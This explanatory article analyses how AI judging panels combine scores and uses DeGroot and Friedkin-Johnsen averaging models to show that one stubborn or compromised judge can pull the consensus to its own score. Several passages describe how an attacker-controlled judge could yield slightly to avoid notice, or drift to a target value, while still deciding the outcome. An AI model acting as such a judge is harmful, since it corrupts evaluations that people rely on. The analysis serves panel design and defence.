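# Whether one stubborn or compromised judge decides the consensus of an AI evaluation panel

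## How AI judging panels reach a score, and how the averaging model describes them

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares pieces of work, usually against a written rubric. Developers use AI judges to grade the answers of other language models, and educational software uses them to mark student essays. Many evaluations use a panel, in which several AI judges score the same item and a fixed rule combines their scores into one panel score. In some panels the judges work alone, while in others they see each other's scores, sometimes with reasons, and revise their own over several rounds.

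When judges can revise their scores, a judge that never changes its own gains another way to influence the result, because it pulls the others toward its score in every round. The DeGroot model, the best-known mathematical model of this process, predicts that such a judge eventually brings the whole panel to its own score. In a later variant, the Friedkin-Johnsen model, members can hold on to part of their first opinion, so the same judge only partly determines the outcome. Which prediction fits AI judges depends on how they revise their scores and how the panel uses the final ones.

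### Why evaluators use panels

The case for panels starts with how much individual judges differ. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve AI judges mark the same 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. The harshest judge's marks were on average 219 points lower than the most lenient judge's. Yet all twelve judges' marks correlated about equally well with human marks (between 0.47 and 0.56), so a check on correlation alone would have missed the gap.

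A single judge can also be biased towards particular models. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found in *Replacing Judges with Juries* that GPT-4, then the usual choice of judge, ranked another version of GPT-4 second in a field where human voters had ranked that version fourth. On one set of questions, GPT-4's agreement with human annotators also ranged from 0.518 to 0.725 (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance) depending on the prompt's wording.

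Pooling several models somewhat reduces the effect of such quirks, but by less than the size of the panel would suggest, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that, by one measure, a panel of 32 models supplied only about two independent votes.

### Panels that score once and panels that exchange scores

The standard example of a panel that scores once is the Panel of LLM Evaluators, or PoLL, which Verga and colleagues introduced in 2024. Three small models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) each scored an answer independently. The panel took the majority verdict on right-or-wrong questions. It averaged ratings from 1 to 5, because three judges often produced no majority. On all three sets of simple factual questions, the panel agreed with human annotators more closely than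 GPT-4 did, at between a seventh and an eighth of the price.

When a panel takes the plain average of three judges' scores, a one-point change in any judge's score changes the result by a third of a point, whatever the other two scores are.

Panels that exchange scores are slightly older. In ChatEval (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), judges with different role prompts discuss the work over several turns. The default is two judges and two turns, with each judge's statement added to the next judge's prompt. The system then averages their final scores or takes a majority vote, without requiring them to agree. On a test of 80 open-ended questions, discussion raised accuracy from 53.8% to 60.0% with ChatGPT as the judge and from 61.3% to 63.8% with GPT-4. The GPT-4 gain is only two questions, which is weak evidence for a method that requires several times as many model calls.

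In *CollabEval* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a current design, each judge first gives an independent score with a confidence rating and a justification. If the judges agree, the process stops. Otherwise they discuss for up to three rounds, speaking in shuffled order, and each judge reads what the earlier speakers wrote. If they still disagree at the end, or their scores have stopped changing, a stronger model reads the whole record and decides.

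The results were mixed. On the relevance of news summaries, the panel matched the human label 49.5% of the time, against 47.7% for Claude 3 Sonnet alone. On factual consistency, Mistral Large alone was more accurate than the panel, at 55.9% to 48.2%. More rounds of discussion made little difference to relevance accuracy, which was 49.4% with one round, 49.5% with two and 48.5% with three.

*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar loop but ends with a majority vote if the judges fail to agree. A judge that never changes its position can block agreement in either design. Under a majority vote, the other judges outvote it unless some of them have adopted its position, whereas CollabEval's final model weighs its reasons along with everyone else's.

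Much less is known about faulty judges when panel members communicate than when they each score once. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) analyses single-round scoring in detail but leaves panels whose judges communicate as an open question, because its proofs assume that the judges' scores are independent, and communication makes them depend on each other.

### One exchange round, step by step

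In the simplest exchange, judges share only numbers. Hirota, Kanna and colleagues (2026), in *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, had panels of fifty AI judges score short passages about a lighthouse from 1 to 100. Before any exchange, each judge received the passage and a "private initial impression score" and returned a first score. The researchers spread the impression scores evenly over the scale, so the judges disagreed widely at the start.

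In each round, the software collects the fifty latest scores and writes a new request for each judge. The request contains the passage, the judge's own previous score, the scores that a fixed set of peers gave in the previous round, and an instruction to reply with only a single whole number. It contains no rubric, no reasons from the peers and no record of earlier rounds. The software stores the number from each reply and, when all fifty are in, builds the next set of requests. Most runs lasted thirty rounds.

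All the judges in this set-up revise at once, using the previous round's scores. CollabEval's judges respond in turn, so later judges react to scores from the current round. Other designs keep the simultaneous revision but share more than scores. In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) show each of two judges the other's previous score and rationale, let them revise or keep their own scores for up to four rounds, and average the two final scores.

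None of this specifies how far a judge should move its score. The request in the lighthouse experiment leaves the judge to decide how much weight to give fourteen peers who all scored the passage lower. A mathematical model of the panel has to specify that weight.

### The DeGroot rule

The model comes from the study of human groups. The social psychologist John French proposed a version in 1956 to measure the power of individuals in a group, and the statistician Morris DeGroot generalised it in 1974 as a way for experts to merge their probability estimates. In the notation of Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, with t counting the rounds, the rule is

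x(t+1) = W x(t)

Here x(t) is the list of all the judges' scores after t rounds, and W is a square table of influence weights with one row per judge. The entry wᵢⱼ is the fraction of judge i's next score that comes from judge j's current score. Written out for one judge in a panel of n, the rule reads

xᵢ(t+1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)

The weights stay the same from round to round. No weight is negative, and each row of weights sums to one, so every new score is a weighted average of the previous round's scores. The scores therefore can never leave the range of the first scores, so a panel that starts between 4 and 9 cannot end at 3, even if 3 is the right answer.

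An example that Proskurnikov and Tempo take from French's work shows where such a panel settles. Judges A and C each give weight 1/2 to their own score and 1/2 to B's, and never see each other's scores. Judge B gives 1/3 to each of the three scores. Suppose A, B and C start with scores of 9, 4 and 6.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scores | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| After round 1 | 6.50 | 6.33 | 5.00 |
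| After round 2 | 6.42 | 5.94 | 5.67 |
| After round 3 | 6.18 | 6.01 | 5.81 |
| After round 4 | 6.09 | 6.00 | 5.91 |

The scores converge on 6, although the plain mean of the first scores is 6.33. This is because a round of exchange doesn't change the weighted average of the three scores with weights 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. That average is (2×9 + 3×4 + 2×6)/7 = 6 for the first scores and (2×6.5 + 3×6.33 + 2×5)/7, again 6, after round 1. Since the average stays at 6 while the three scores draw together, they must meet at 6.

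A panel in which every judge revises settles on a weighted average of its first scores, and the weights depend only on W. Each judge's weight is its share of the outcome, which French called social power. It is how far the final score moves when that judge's first score moves by one point. Judge B has the largest share, 3/7, because both of the other judges take its score into account when they revise.

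Some panels never settle on final scores, such as two judges that start with different scores and keep copying each other's last one. But Proskurnikov and Tempo show that scores always settle if every judge keeps some weight on its own current score. They settle on one common value, whatever the first scores were, if and only if at least one judge influences all the others, directly or through intermediaries. Two stubborn judges with different scores violate that condition. A single stubborn judge does not, so the panel still reaches agreement, but on that judge's score.

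AI judges don't compute this sum themselves. A researcher estimates the weights afterwards to summarise the judges' behaviour. Experiments are needed to test whether one fixed table of weights can summarise a language model's revisions. Early evidence suggests that rules of this family are useful. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) fits both the DeGroot and the Friedkin-Johnsen model to groups of language models, and *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) reports that the Friedkin-Johnsen model describes such groups "surprisingly accurately".

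### Five judges, one of them fixed

Suppose five judges score the same piece of work on a ten-point scale. Four give it 8 and the fifth gives it 2. Each of the first four gives weight 1/5 to every judge, including itself, so its row in W is (1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5). The fifth judge puts all its weight on itself, so its row is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and its score stays at 2 in every round.

For comparison, suppose first that the fifth judge revised its score like the rest. All five would then compute the same average, (4×8 + 2)/5 = 6.8, and agree after one round of exchange. Each judge would have a one-fifth share in the result, so the panel would report the same score as one that took the plain mean without any exchange.

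If the fifth judge always stays at 2, the four ordinary judges still move to 6.8 in the first round, but the next average is lower again.

In the averaging model, a stubborn judge is represented by a row with a single 1 in it. Noorazar (2020), in *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics*, lists "leader", "media" and "inflexible agent" among the names authors have used for such a member, and distinguishes it from a partially stubborn one, which changes its opinion but keeps some weight on its first. None of these terms explains why a judge's score doesn't change. In an AI panel there are at least four possible reasons, and they call for different responses.

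The judge may have a good reason to return the same number after reading the others' scores, because nothing in them addresses the flaw it found. This makes suppressing stubborn judges harder to justify, since the 2 may be correct and the four 8s may share a mistake. Hu and colleagues point out this weakness in majority voting, where the minority is sometimes right.

The designer may also have written the disagreement into the prompt. Song and colleagues pair a judge told to be strict with one told to be lenient. Even with no exchange between judges, the strict prompt lowered the average mark on Korean essays from 3.35 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Because such a prompt applies in every round, it can keep the score down long after the judge's peers have given theirs.

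Technical faults also produce stubborn judges. When a request kept failing, the software of Hirota and colleagues carried the judge's previous score forward, and the other judges read it as new. A judge that permanently loses its connection in round 1 is therefore stubborn from then on. The repeated score can also be meaningless. Acharya and colleagues describe judges whose badly formatted output made the software record zero on every criterion. With the smallest of their thirteen models, such failures reached 33% on one set of multilingual prompts. A recorded zero that the software then repeated each round would affect the panel just as a harsh judge that never changes its score does.

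Finally, an outsider may control the judge. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* studies a single adversarial agent that tries to take over a group's consensus. A compromised judge need not be stubborn, though. To avoid notice, an attacker could let the judge's score drift slightly towards the other judges' scores while keeping it well below them.

An observer can't tell these cases apart from the scores alone, because each appears as a 2 followed by another 2. When judges also share their reasons, the observer has more evidence, since a convinced judge might give a new argument, while a dead connection produces none.

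### What it means for one judge to determine the score

The claim that one judge "determines" the panel's score can mean three things, and the five-judge panel shows that they come apart.

In the strongest version of the claim, the final score equals the stubborn judge's own, so the panel reports 2 and the other four judges' 8s have no effect. The DeGroot model predicts this outcome in the long run. Real panels stop early, after two turns by default in ChatEval and after at most three rounds in CollabEval, so the scores they report may not match the long-run prediction.

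A weaker version of the claim is that the stubborn judge has more than half the share of the outcome, so its score counts for more than all the others combined, even if the panel ends somewhere between 2 and 8. In the plain mean of five scores, its share is only one fifth, because raising its score from 2 to 3 would raise the mean by 0.2, from 6.8 to 7.0.

The version that matters most in practice is that the judge's presence flips a verdict. Suppose the work needs a 7 to pass. The four ordinary judges alone would pass it with an 8. With the fifth judge on the panel the plain mean is 6.8, and the work fails. No exchange has taken place, and the judge that decided the case holds only a fifth of the outcome. (The median of the five scores is 8, so a different rule for the final score would have passed the work.)

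The stubborn judge could also have determined the panel's score completely without changing any verdict, for example by giving 7.5 and drawing the whole panel to exactly that score.

Small shifts in scores can flip many verdicts when many pieces of work score near the pass mark. In Sunkavalli's audit, the share of false fails at a pass mark reached 56% in the worst case. Calibrating the judges against a sample of human-marked essays reduced it to 10%.

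## What repeated averaging predicts when one judge never moves

In the five-judge panel, the four ordinary judges start at 8 and stand at 6.8 after one exchange round. In round 2 each of them averages four scores of 6.8 and one of 2, which gives 5.84. Their distance from the stubborn judge's score has gone from 6 to 4.8 to 3.84, losing a fifth each time. This is because an ordinary judge takes four-fifths of its next score from judges at the current distance and one-fifth from a judge at distance zero. After t rounds the ordinary judges' score is

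2 + 6(0.8)ᵗ

which gets as close to 2 as one likes if the exchange goes on long enough. The starting score of 8 only sets the size of the first gap. Had the four judges started at 10, or at 3, the same factor would have worn that gap away too.

This example is unusually simple because the four ordinary judges agree from the start and weigh everyone equally. The result holds without either assumption, but the general case needs a proof.

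### The proof

Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2019), in *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent*, list the stubborn judge first and split the table of influence weights, W, into blocks. The stubborn judge's row is a 1 followed by zeros. In the other rows, the first column, r, holds the weight each ordinary judge gives the stubborn one, and the remaining square block, Q, holds the weights the ordinary judges give themselves and each other. In the five-judge panel, r has four entries and Q is four-by-four, and every entry in both is 1/5.

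Write s for the stubborn judge's fixed score and y(t) for the list of ordinary scores after t rounds. The DeGroot rule then becomes

y(t+1) = Q y(t) + r s

and applying it t times gives

y(t) = Qᵗ y(0) + (I + Q + Q² + … + Qᵗ⁻¹) r s

Here Qᵗ is the product of t copies of Q, and I is the identity table, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first term is what remains of the ordinary judges' first scores, and the second is what they have taken over from the stubborn judge. The proof must show that the first term tends to zero and the second to s.

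In the first term, the sum of judge i's row in Qᵗ is the fraction of that judge's current score that still comes from the ordinary judges' first scores. Before any exchange the fraction is 1. After one round it is below 1 for every judge that gives some weight to the stubborn judge. After two rounds it is also below 1 for every judge that gives weight to one of those judges, and so on. The fraction never rises, because the stubborn judge gives no weight to the others' scores. If there are m ordinary judges, all m fractions are below 1 after at most m rounds. If c is the largest fraction after m rounds, no fraction exceeds c² after 2m rounds or c³ after 3m rounds, so Qᵗ shrinks to zero.

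The second term is a geometric series written with tables of numbers. Multiplying it out, all the middle terms cancel:

(I − Q)(I + Q + … + Qᵗ⁻¹) = I − Qᵗ

Since Qᵗ goes to zero, the right-hand side tends to I, and the series tends to the inverse of I − Q. The ordinary scores therefore tend to

(I − Q)⁻¹ r s

This value does not depend on the weights. Every row of W sums to 1, so each ordinary judge's weights in Q and its weight in r add to 1. If **1** stands for a list of ones, then Q**1** + r = **1**, so r = (I − Q)**1**. Multiplying both sides by (I − Q)⁻¹ gives (I − Q)⁻¹r = **1**, so every ordinary score tends to s. In the five-judge panel, the series is 1/5 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 1/5 × 5 = 1.

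### Why a small influence weight doesn't help in the long run

Four judges who agree with each other, and who give a dissenter only a fifth of their weight, still end up with no influence on the consensus. Tracing one score backwards shows why. We start with an ordinary judge's score after round t and pick one of the scores that went into it, with probability equal to its weight. We then do the same for the score we picked, and continue back to the start. If the trace reaches the stubborn judge, it stays there, because that judge's score comes only from its own earlier score. In the five-judge panel, each step from an ordinary judge has a one-in-five chance of reaching the stubborn judge, so the chance of getting back to the start without doing so is (0.8)ᵗ. This equals the weight that the initial 8s still carry after t rounds, which shrinks toward zero as t grows.

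Lowering the weight on the stubborn judge slows the panel's convergence, but the panel still ends at that judge's score of 2. If every ordinary judge gives the stubborn judge a weight of w, the gap between their scores and 2 is multiplied by 1 − w each round. The gap halves in a little over three rounds when w is 1/5, about 14 when w is 1/20, and about 69 when w is 1/100.

The four ordinary judges stay at 8 forever if the weight is exactly zero, but any weight above zero, however small, eventually brings them to 2. Over a fixed number of rounds, the result changes gradually with the weight. With a weight of 1/100, for example, the ordinary judges have only fallen to 7.76 after four rounds. The end point alone is therefore a poor guide for a real panel, and the speed of convergence has to be considered too.

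The panel still ends at the stubborn judge's score of 2, but more slowly, if the ordinary judges give extra weight to their own current scores. Suppose each puts half its weight on its own latest score and spreads the other half evenly over all five judges. Its weight on the stubborn judge is then 1/10, so the gap shrinks by a tenth per round. The end point does change if judges keep giving weight to their first scores in every round. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) found a similar pattern in debates between language models. Prompts that led models to trust their own answers more made the debates longer, but the models still tended to converge on a single answer, although this wasn't guaranteed.

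### What the result needs

The stubborn judge's influence has to reach every other judge, but it can do so through intermediaries. According to Abrahamsson and colleagues, earlier work assumed that every ordinary agent gives some weight to the stubborn one. They showed that only one ordinary agent needs to do so, provided that the ordinary agents all influence one another, directly or indirectly. Under the general condition for agreement in Proskurnikov and Tempo, even this mutual influence is unnecessary, and a chain of influence from the stubborn judge to each of the others is enough.

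Suppose only one ordinary judge in the five-judge panel can see the stubborn judge's score. That judge weighs all five scores equally, while the other three weigh only the four ordinary scores equally. After one round, the exposed judge is at 6.8 and the other three are still at 8. After two rounds, they are at 6.56 and 7.7. From then on, their distance from the stubborn judge's score of 2 shrinks by 5% a round, compared with 20% in the original panel. Hiding the stubborn judge from most of the panel therefore slows the move to 2 but does not prevent it.

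Such chains matter in panels like those in the lighthouse experiment of Hirota and colleagues, where each judge saw only scores from its "immediate vicinity". A stubborn judge outside that vicinity could influence a judge only through shared peers or longer chains.

The whole panel converges on the stubborn judge's score only if that judge influences every other judge, directly or through others. Two judges that read only each other will settle on their own score whatever the stubborn judge does, and any judge influenced by both the pair and the stubborn judge will end up somewhere between the two scores.

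A judge that moves slightly can still decide most of the consensus. If the fifth judge gives a total weight of 5% to the other four and keeps 95% on itself, it moves a little each round, and the other judges' first scores now affect the outcome. Its share of the outcome is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05) = 80%, where 0.2 is the weight it receives from each ordinary judge and 0.05 is the total weight it gives them. The panel settles on 3.2. If it gives the others a total weight of only 1%, its share is 95% and the panel settles on 2.3. An attacker who lets a compromised judge yield slightly, to look less suspicious, therefore loses very little influence.

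The judge also doesn't need to hold one score from the beginning. In *On the Impact of Random Actions on Opinion Dynamics*, Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2020) replace the stubborn agent with a "drifting" one, which changes over time but settles on a fixed value regardless of what the others do. The other agents converge to that value. This happens in score averaging because, as before, old differences keep shrinking while the drifting judge's score settles. A compromised judge that moves from 2 to 4 over a few rounds and then stays there will bring the panel to 4.

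Their results also cover panels that exchange verdicts and not scores. In this model each agent has some probability of voting 1, and the others see only the vote itself. Each agent then moves its probability part of the way towards the weighted average of the votes. If one agent always votes 0, the others' probabilities of voting 1 tend to zero. (The formula printed in both papers has them tending to 1, but the proofs and the surrounding text make clear that the agents adopt the stubborn agent's value.)

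The proof shows that the expected value of a weighted average of the ordinary agents' probabilities shrinks by a fixed factor every round. With some further work, Abrahamsson and colleagues conclude from this that a large deviation from zero becomes ever less likely. They list as open the stronger claim that the probabilities go to zero in almost every run. For a fully stubborn agent, though, the shrinking average already implies this claim. The expected values fall geometrically, so their sum over all rounds is finite, and the average must therefore go to zero with probability one.

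Without a stubborn agent, the same model behaves erratically. In the simulations, all the agents could nearly agree on 0 and then jump together towards 1 within a few steps.

The prediction doesn't strictly need a fixed table of weights. Hunter and Zaman (2018), in *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents Under Time-Varying Dynamics*, study a social network in which agents post at random times, and each post is a noisy version of the agent's opinion that is right on average. AI judges may be noisy in a similar way, since a model can return different scores when asked twice. The stubborn agents still determine where the expected opinions end up, even if readers respond less and less to new posts, as long as that decline isn't too fast. This holds on average, but with noisy scores and constant weights, any one panel can keep fluctuating around the stubborn judge's score without settling on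 it.

### Two stubborn judges

A second stubborn judge with the same score changes only how fast the panel converges on that score. Two judges fixed at 2 in a panel of ten move the others toward 2 as fast as one does in a panel of five.

If the second stubborn judge has a different score, the panel can't fully agree, but the ordinary judges still settle on weighted averages of the two fixed scores. Proskurnikov and Tempo give an example with three members, two of them stubborn, in which the third gives weight 1/3 to each member, including itself. If the stubborn judges stay at 2 and 9 and the ordinary judge starts at 8, its next scores are 6.33, 5.78 and 5.59. Its score settles when averaging no longer changes it, so x = (2 + 9 + x)/3, which gives x = 5.5 regardless of the starting score.

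Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, explain such mixtures with a random walk, which is the earlier backward trace with two possible stopping points. The walk starts at an ordinary judge and moves from judge to judge, taking each step with probability equal to the influence weight, until it reaches a stubborn judge. The ordinary judge's final score is the average of the stubborn judges' scores, each weighted by the chance that the walk stops at that judge. In the example both chances are one half, so the final score is ½ × 2 + ½ × 9 = 5.5.

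The walk gives the right answer because settled scores and expected stopping scores follow the same averaging rule. A judge's settled score is the weighted average of the settled scores it reads, and the expected stopping score of a walk that starts at that judge is the weighted average of the expected stopping scores one step later. If there is only one stubborn judge and its influence can reach everyone, the walk can stop only at that judge, so everyone settles on its score, as in the takeover result.

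If a panel of five contains both stubborn judges and three ordinary judges that start at 8, with equal weights throughout, the plain mean of the first scores is 7.0. With unlimited exchange, the three ordinary judges move to 5.5, and so does the panel mean. That result is the average of the two stubborn judges' scores, so the ordinary judges' first scores have no effect on it, even though those three judges agreed and were a majority of the panel.

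Who reads whom affects only the speed of convergence when one judge is stubborn, but it also affects the final scores when two are. If each ordinary judge gives three times as much weight to the judge at 2 as to the judge at 9, the walk stops at 2 three times out of four, and the ordinary judges settle on 3.75. The ordinary judges can also end up disagreeing with each other. If five judges are in a row, with the two at the ends fixed at 2 and 9 and each of the others averaging its two neighbours, the middle three settle at 3.75, 5.5 and 7.25, by a formula that Ghaderi and Srikant derive for such a line. This lasting, evenly spread disagreement could easily be mistaken for honest differences of opinion.

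### How fast the panel moves

The panel score in the five-judge example is the mean of four moving scores and one fixed score, which works out at

2 + 4.8(0.8)ᵗ

The stubborn judge's share of this mean is 1 − (0.8)ᵗ⁺¹, so if it had stayed at 3 instead of 2, the panel score after t rounds would have been higher by that amount.

| Exchange rounds | Ordinary judges' score | Panel mean | Stubborn judge's share |
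|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 20% |
| 1 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 36% |
| 2 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 49% |
| 3 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 59% |
| 4 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 67% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 91% |

By round 3 the stubborn judge has more weight than the other four combined, even though the panel score is still well above 2. A verdict can flip sooner than that. With a pass mark of 7, the median of the first scores would have passed the work, but after one exchange round no judge's score is above 6.8, so the median fails it too.

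Unequal weights can produce a similar pace. Proskurnikov and Tempo also give an example of a group of four in which one member is stubborn at 0.6. The other three start at −1, −0.2 and 1, and give the stubborn member between 34% and 45% of the weight. Applying their weights repeatedly moves the three to 0.27, 0.31 and 0.43 after one round, and to 0.51, 0.50 and 0.52 after three. By then they nearly agree with each other and have moved most of the way to 0.6.

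If each ordinary judge in a panel of n gives every judge a weight of 1/n, the gap between the ordinary judges' average and the stubborn judge's score is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each round. After n rounds, roughly a third of the gap is left, whatever the size of the panel (33% for five judges, 36% for fifty). The stubborn judge therefore needs about ten times as many rounds to pull a panel ten times as large equally far. After t rounds, the stubborn judge's share of the panel's mean is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵗ⁺¹.

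| Judges in the panel | Share with no exchange | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds | Rounds until share exceeds half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 88% | 97% | 1 |
| 3 | 33% | 70% | 87% | 1 |
| 5 | 20% | 49% | 67% | 3 |
| 10 | 10% | 27% | 41% | 6 |
| 50 | 2% | 6% | 10% | 34 |

Ghaderi and Srikant reach the same proportionality for a slightly different rule, in which agents ignore their own current opinion and average everyone else's. They measure time, in effect, by the number of rounds it takes the gap to shrink to about a third of its size. With one fully stubborn agent in a group where everyone reads everyone, this number is between n − 1 and 2(n − 1).

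Sparser networks can be much slower. If the agents sit in a ring and each reads only its two neighbours, the time grows with the square of the group's size. For a ring of fifty, the exact rate gives about 500 rounds, compared with 49 when everyone reads everyone. But if the ordinary agents read only the stubborn one, they adopt its opinion at once.

The ordinary judges agree with each other long before they reach the stubborn judge's score. When everyone reads everyone and no one is stubborn, the time to reach agreement does not grow with the size of the group. If the four ordinary judges had started at 10, 9, 7 and 6 instead of all at 8, one round of equal weighting would have put all four at 6.8, and they would then have drifted down together. Someone reading the score sheet after round 1 would see four judges in agreement and one outlier, and the later rounds would look as if the outlier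 were persuading the others.

This makes it risky to keep a panel talking until it agrees. If the five judges had to continue until all their scores were within one point of each other, they would need nine rounds, and the panel mean would fall to 2.6. With a limit of two rounds, the mean would be 5.1. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) proposes stopping a debate according to how closely the positions align, because a fixed number of rounds wastes computation on easy questions. That is sensible when all the participants are honest, but with a stubborn judge on the panel, such a rule would allow the most rounds when that judge disagrees most with the others.

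### How long published panels run

According to *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, debates between language models typically involve three to five agents and lasted two rounds in early work and three to five rounds later. The judging panels of Chan and colleagues, Song and colleagues, and Qian and colleagues run for similarly few rounds. Qian and colleagues' panels average 2.07 to 2.34 rounds, where a lone judge's single pass would count as one round.

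Designers have other reasons to stop there. Chan and colleagues found no significant improvement from additional turns, and suspected that longer conversations hurt the models' performance. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) had language models debate whether a document was relevant to a search query. It took 651 cases in which the models agreed after the first round and continued the debate to round five. The agreement survived the second round in 96% of these cases. Among cases still ambiguous after two rounds, however, further debate pushed the models towards wrongly calling documents irrelevant. These findings don't concern stubborn judges, but a short limit also restricts how far such a judge can pull a panel.

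How much protection it gives depends on the size of the panel, and most of these panels are small. If every other judge weighed all scores equally, a stubborn judge would determine 10% of the outcome after four rounds in a panel of fifty, 67% in a panel of five, and 97% in a panel of two, the size that Song and colleagues use. Judges that speak in turn, as in the design of Qian and colleagues, would move somewhat faster, because the later speakers average scores that the earlier ones have already lowered.

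The lighthouse panels, by contrast, were large and ran for many rounds. If all fifty judges had read each other with equal weights for thirty rounds, one stubborn judge would have had about 47% of the weight in the final mean, up from 2% at the start.

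## What changes when the other judges keep some weight on their first scores

In the DeGroot model, a stubborn judge decides the consensus because the other judges use their first scores only once, and the influence of those scores shrinks each round without being restored. The outcome changes if every judge gives some weight to its own first score in every round.

In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen extended the DeGroot model to let people keep some weight on their first opinions. According to Proskurnikov and Tempo, their version is one of the few models of opinion formation that experiments with small and medium-sized groups of people have supported.

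### The rule and its limit

In the notation of Wang, Swartling Sennhed and colleagues (2026), in *Intransigence or compromise*, the Friedkin-Johnsen rule is

y(t+1) = (I − Θ)W y(t) + Θ y(0)

Here y(t) lists the scores of all the judges after t rounds, including the stubborn one, and W is the same table of influence weights as before. Θ is a table with zeros everywhere except on the diagonal, where the entry θᵢ is the weight that judge i keeps on its own first score. Written out for one judge, the rule reads

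yᵢ(t+1) = (1 − θᵢ) × (weighted average of the current scores) + θᵢ × yᵢ(0)

A judge's stubbornness, θ, can range from 0, where the judge follows the DeGroot rule, to 1, where it never changes its score.

Suppose each of the four ordinary judges has θ = 0.1. The average of the five first scores is 6.8, so after round 1 each ordinary judge's score is 0.9 × 6.8 + 0.1 × 8 = 6.92. After round 2 it is 6.14, compared with 5.84 under the DeGroot rule. As the ordinary judges' scores fall, the pull back toward 8 grows stronger and the pull toward the stubborn judge's score weakens. Their scores settle at 4.14, where the two pulls balance.

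The general limit comes from the same steps as the takeover proof. With A standing for (I − Θ)W, applying the rule t times gives

y(t) = Aᵗ y(0) + (I + A + … + Aᵗ⁻¹) Θ y(0)

Each row of A sums to 1 − θᵢ. If every θᵢ is above zero, Aᵗ shrinks to zero and the series tends to the inverse of I − A, so the scores tend to

y(∞) = (I − (I − Θ)W)⁻¹ Θ y(0)

In the takeover proof, only the stubborn judge's score was added again in every round, so the final result depended on that score alone. Here, every judge with θ above zero adds its first score again each round, so the result depends on all of those scores.

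Proskurnikov and Tempo show that the formula also holds when some judges have θ = 0, as long as each of them is influenced, directly or through others, by a judge with θ above zero. If only the stubborn judge has θ above zero, the formula gives every judge the stubborn judge's score, so that judge again decides the consensus.

Each final score is still a weighted average of the first scores. The panel therefore can't leave the range of the first scores under either model, a limit that *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) states for both. (It can fail if a judge holds on to some view other than its first score.)

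An AI judge usually has no memory between requests, so it can keep weight on its first score only if the request repeats that score, rereading the work leads it to the same judgement, or software applies the weight. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a software layer that calculates each agent's degree of belief by formula. When the layer's forgetting option is on, each message moves the belief part of the way towards the new evidence and part of the way back to its starting value, which is exactly a Friedkin-Johnsen step.

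### Why the judges go on disagreeing

Once the scores settle, each ordinary judge's score is θ times its own first score plus (1 − θ) times a weighted average of the panel's settled scores. If the ordinary judges all use the same influence weights and the same θ, the weighted-average term is the same for all of them, so any two of them end up θ times as far apart as they began.

Suppose the four ordinary judges start at 10, 9, 7 and 6 instead of all at 8. With θ = 0.1 they settle at 4.3, 4.2, 4.0 and 3.9, and with θ = 0.5 at 8.0, 7.5, 6.5 and 6.0. The stubborn judge stays at 2 in both cases. The judges no longer agree on a single score, so "the consensus" has to mean a number that the software calculates from their final scores. If it uses the plain mean, the consensus is 3.7 with θ = 0.1 and 6.0 with θ = 0.5.

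The stubborn judge's share of the outcome is then the average weight its first score carries in all the judges' final scores, including its own. Proskurnikov and Tempo call this influence centrality and treat it as the extension of French's social power to groups that never agree.

Reynolds and Tudisco (2023), in *Unique Nash equilibrium of a nonlinear model of opinion dynamics on networks*, call the end state of such a group a "compromise" to distinguish it from consensus. In their account, each member behaves as if it were minimising the sum of its squared distance from its peers' opinions, weighted by 1 − θ, and its squared distance from its own fixed view, weighted by θ. The group settles where no member can lower its own sum by moving alone. It cannot settle in full agreement if any member's fixed view differs from the shared opinion, because that member could lower its sum by moving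 slightly back towards its own view.

Proskurnikov and Tempo's four-person group shows how large the lasting differences can be. Under the DeGroot rule, all four members end at the stubborn member's 0.6. In a second version, each member's weight on its first opinion equals the weight it gives itself in W, which is 22%, 21.5% and 28.6% for the three members who can change their opinions. These three start at −1, −0.2 and 1, and solving the equations for this version gives final opinions of 0.17, 0.35 and 0.67. The third stays above 0.6 because its first opinion keeps pulling it up.

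Friedkin and Johnsen's own theory normally assumes this link between self-confidence and attachment to the first opinion. In the five-judge panel, this assumption would set θ at 0.2.

### The stubborn judge's share in the five-judge panel

The peer pull, ψ, is the share of a judge's settled score that comes from its peers rather than from its own first score. In the five-judge panel, where the average each judge reads includes its own current score, ψ is 1 − θ.

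| Weight on own first score (θ) | Peer pull (ψ) | Ordinary judges settle at | Panel mean | Stubborn judge's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 71% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 5.75 | 5.0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 33% |
| 1 | 0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 20% |

The shares follow from a short calculation. If all the judges read each other with equal weights and the settled panel mean is m, then judge i settles at (1 − θᵢ)m + θᵢyᵢ(0). Averaging this over the panel and cancelling m from both sides leaves

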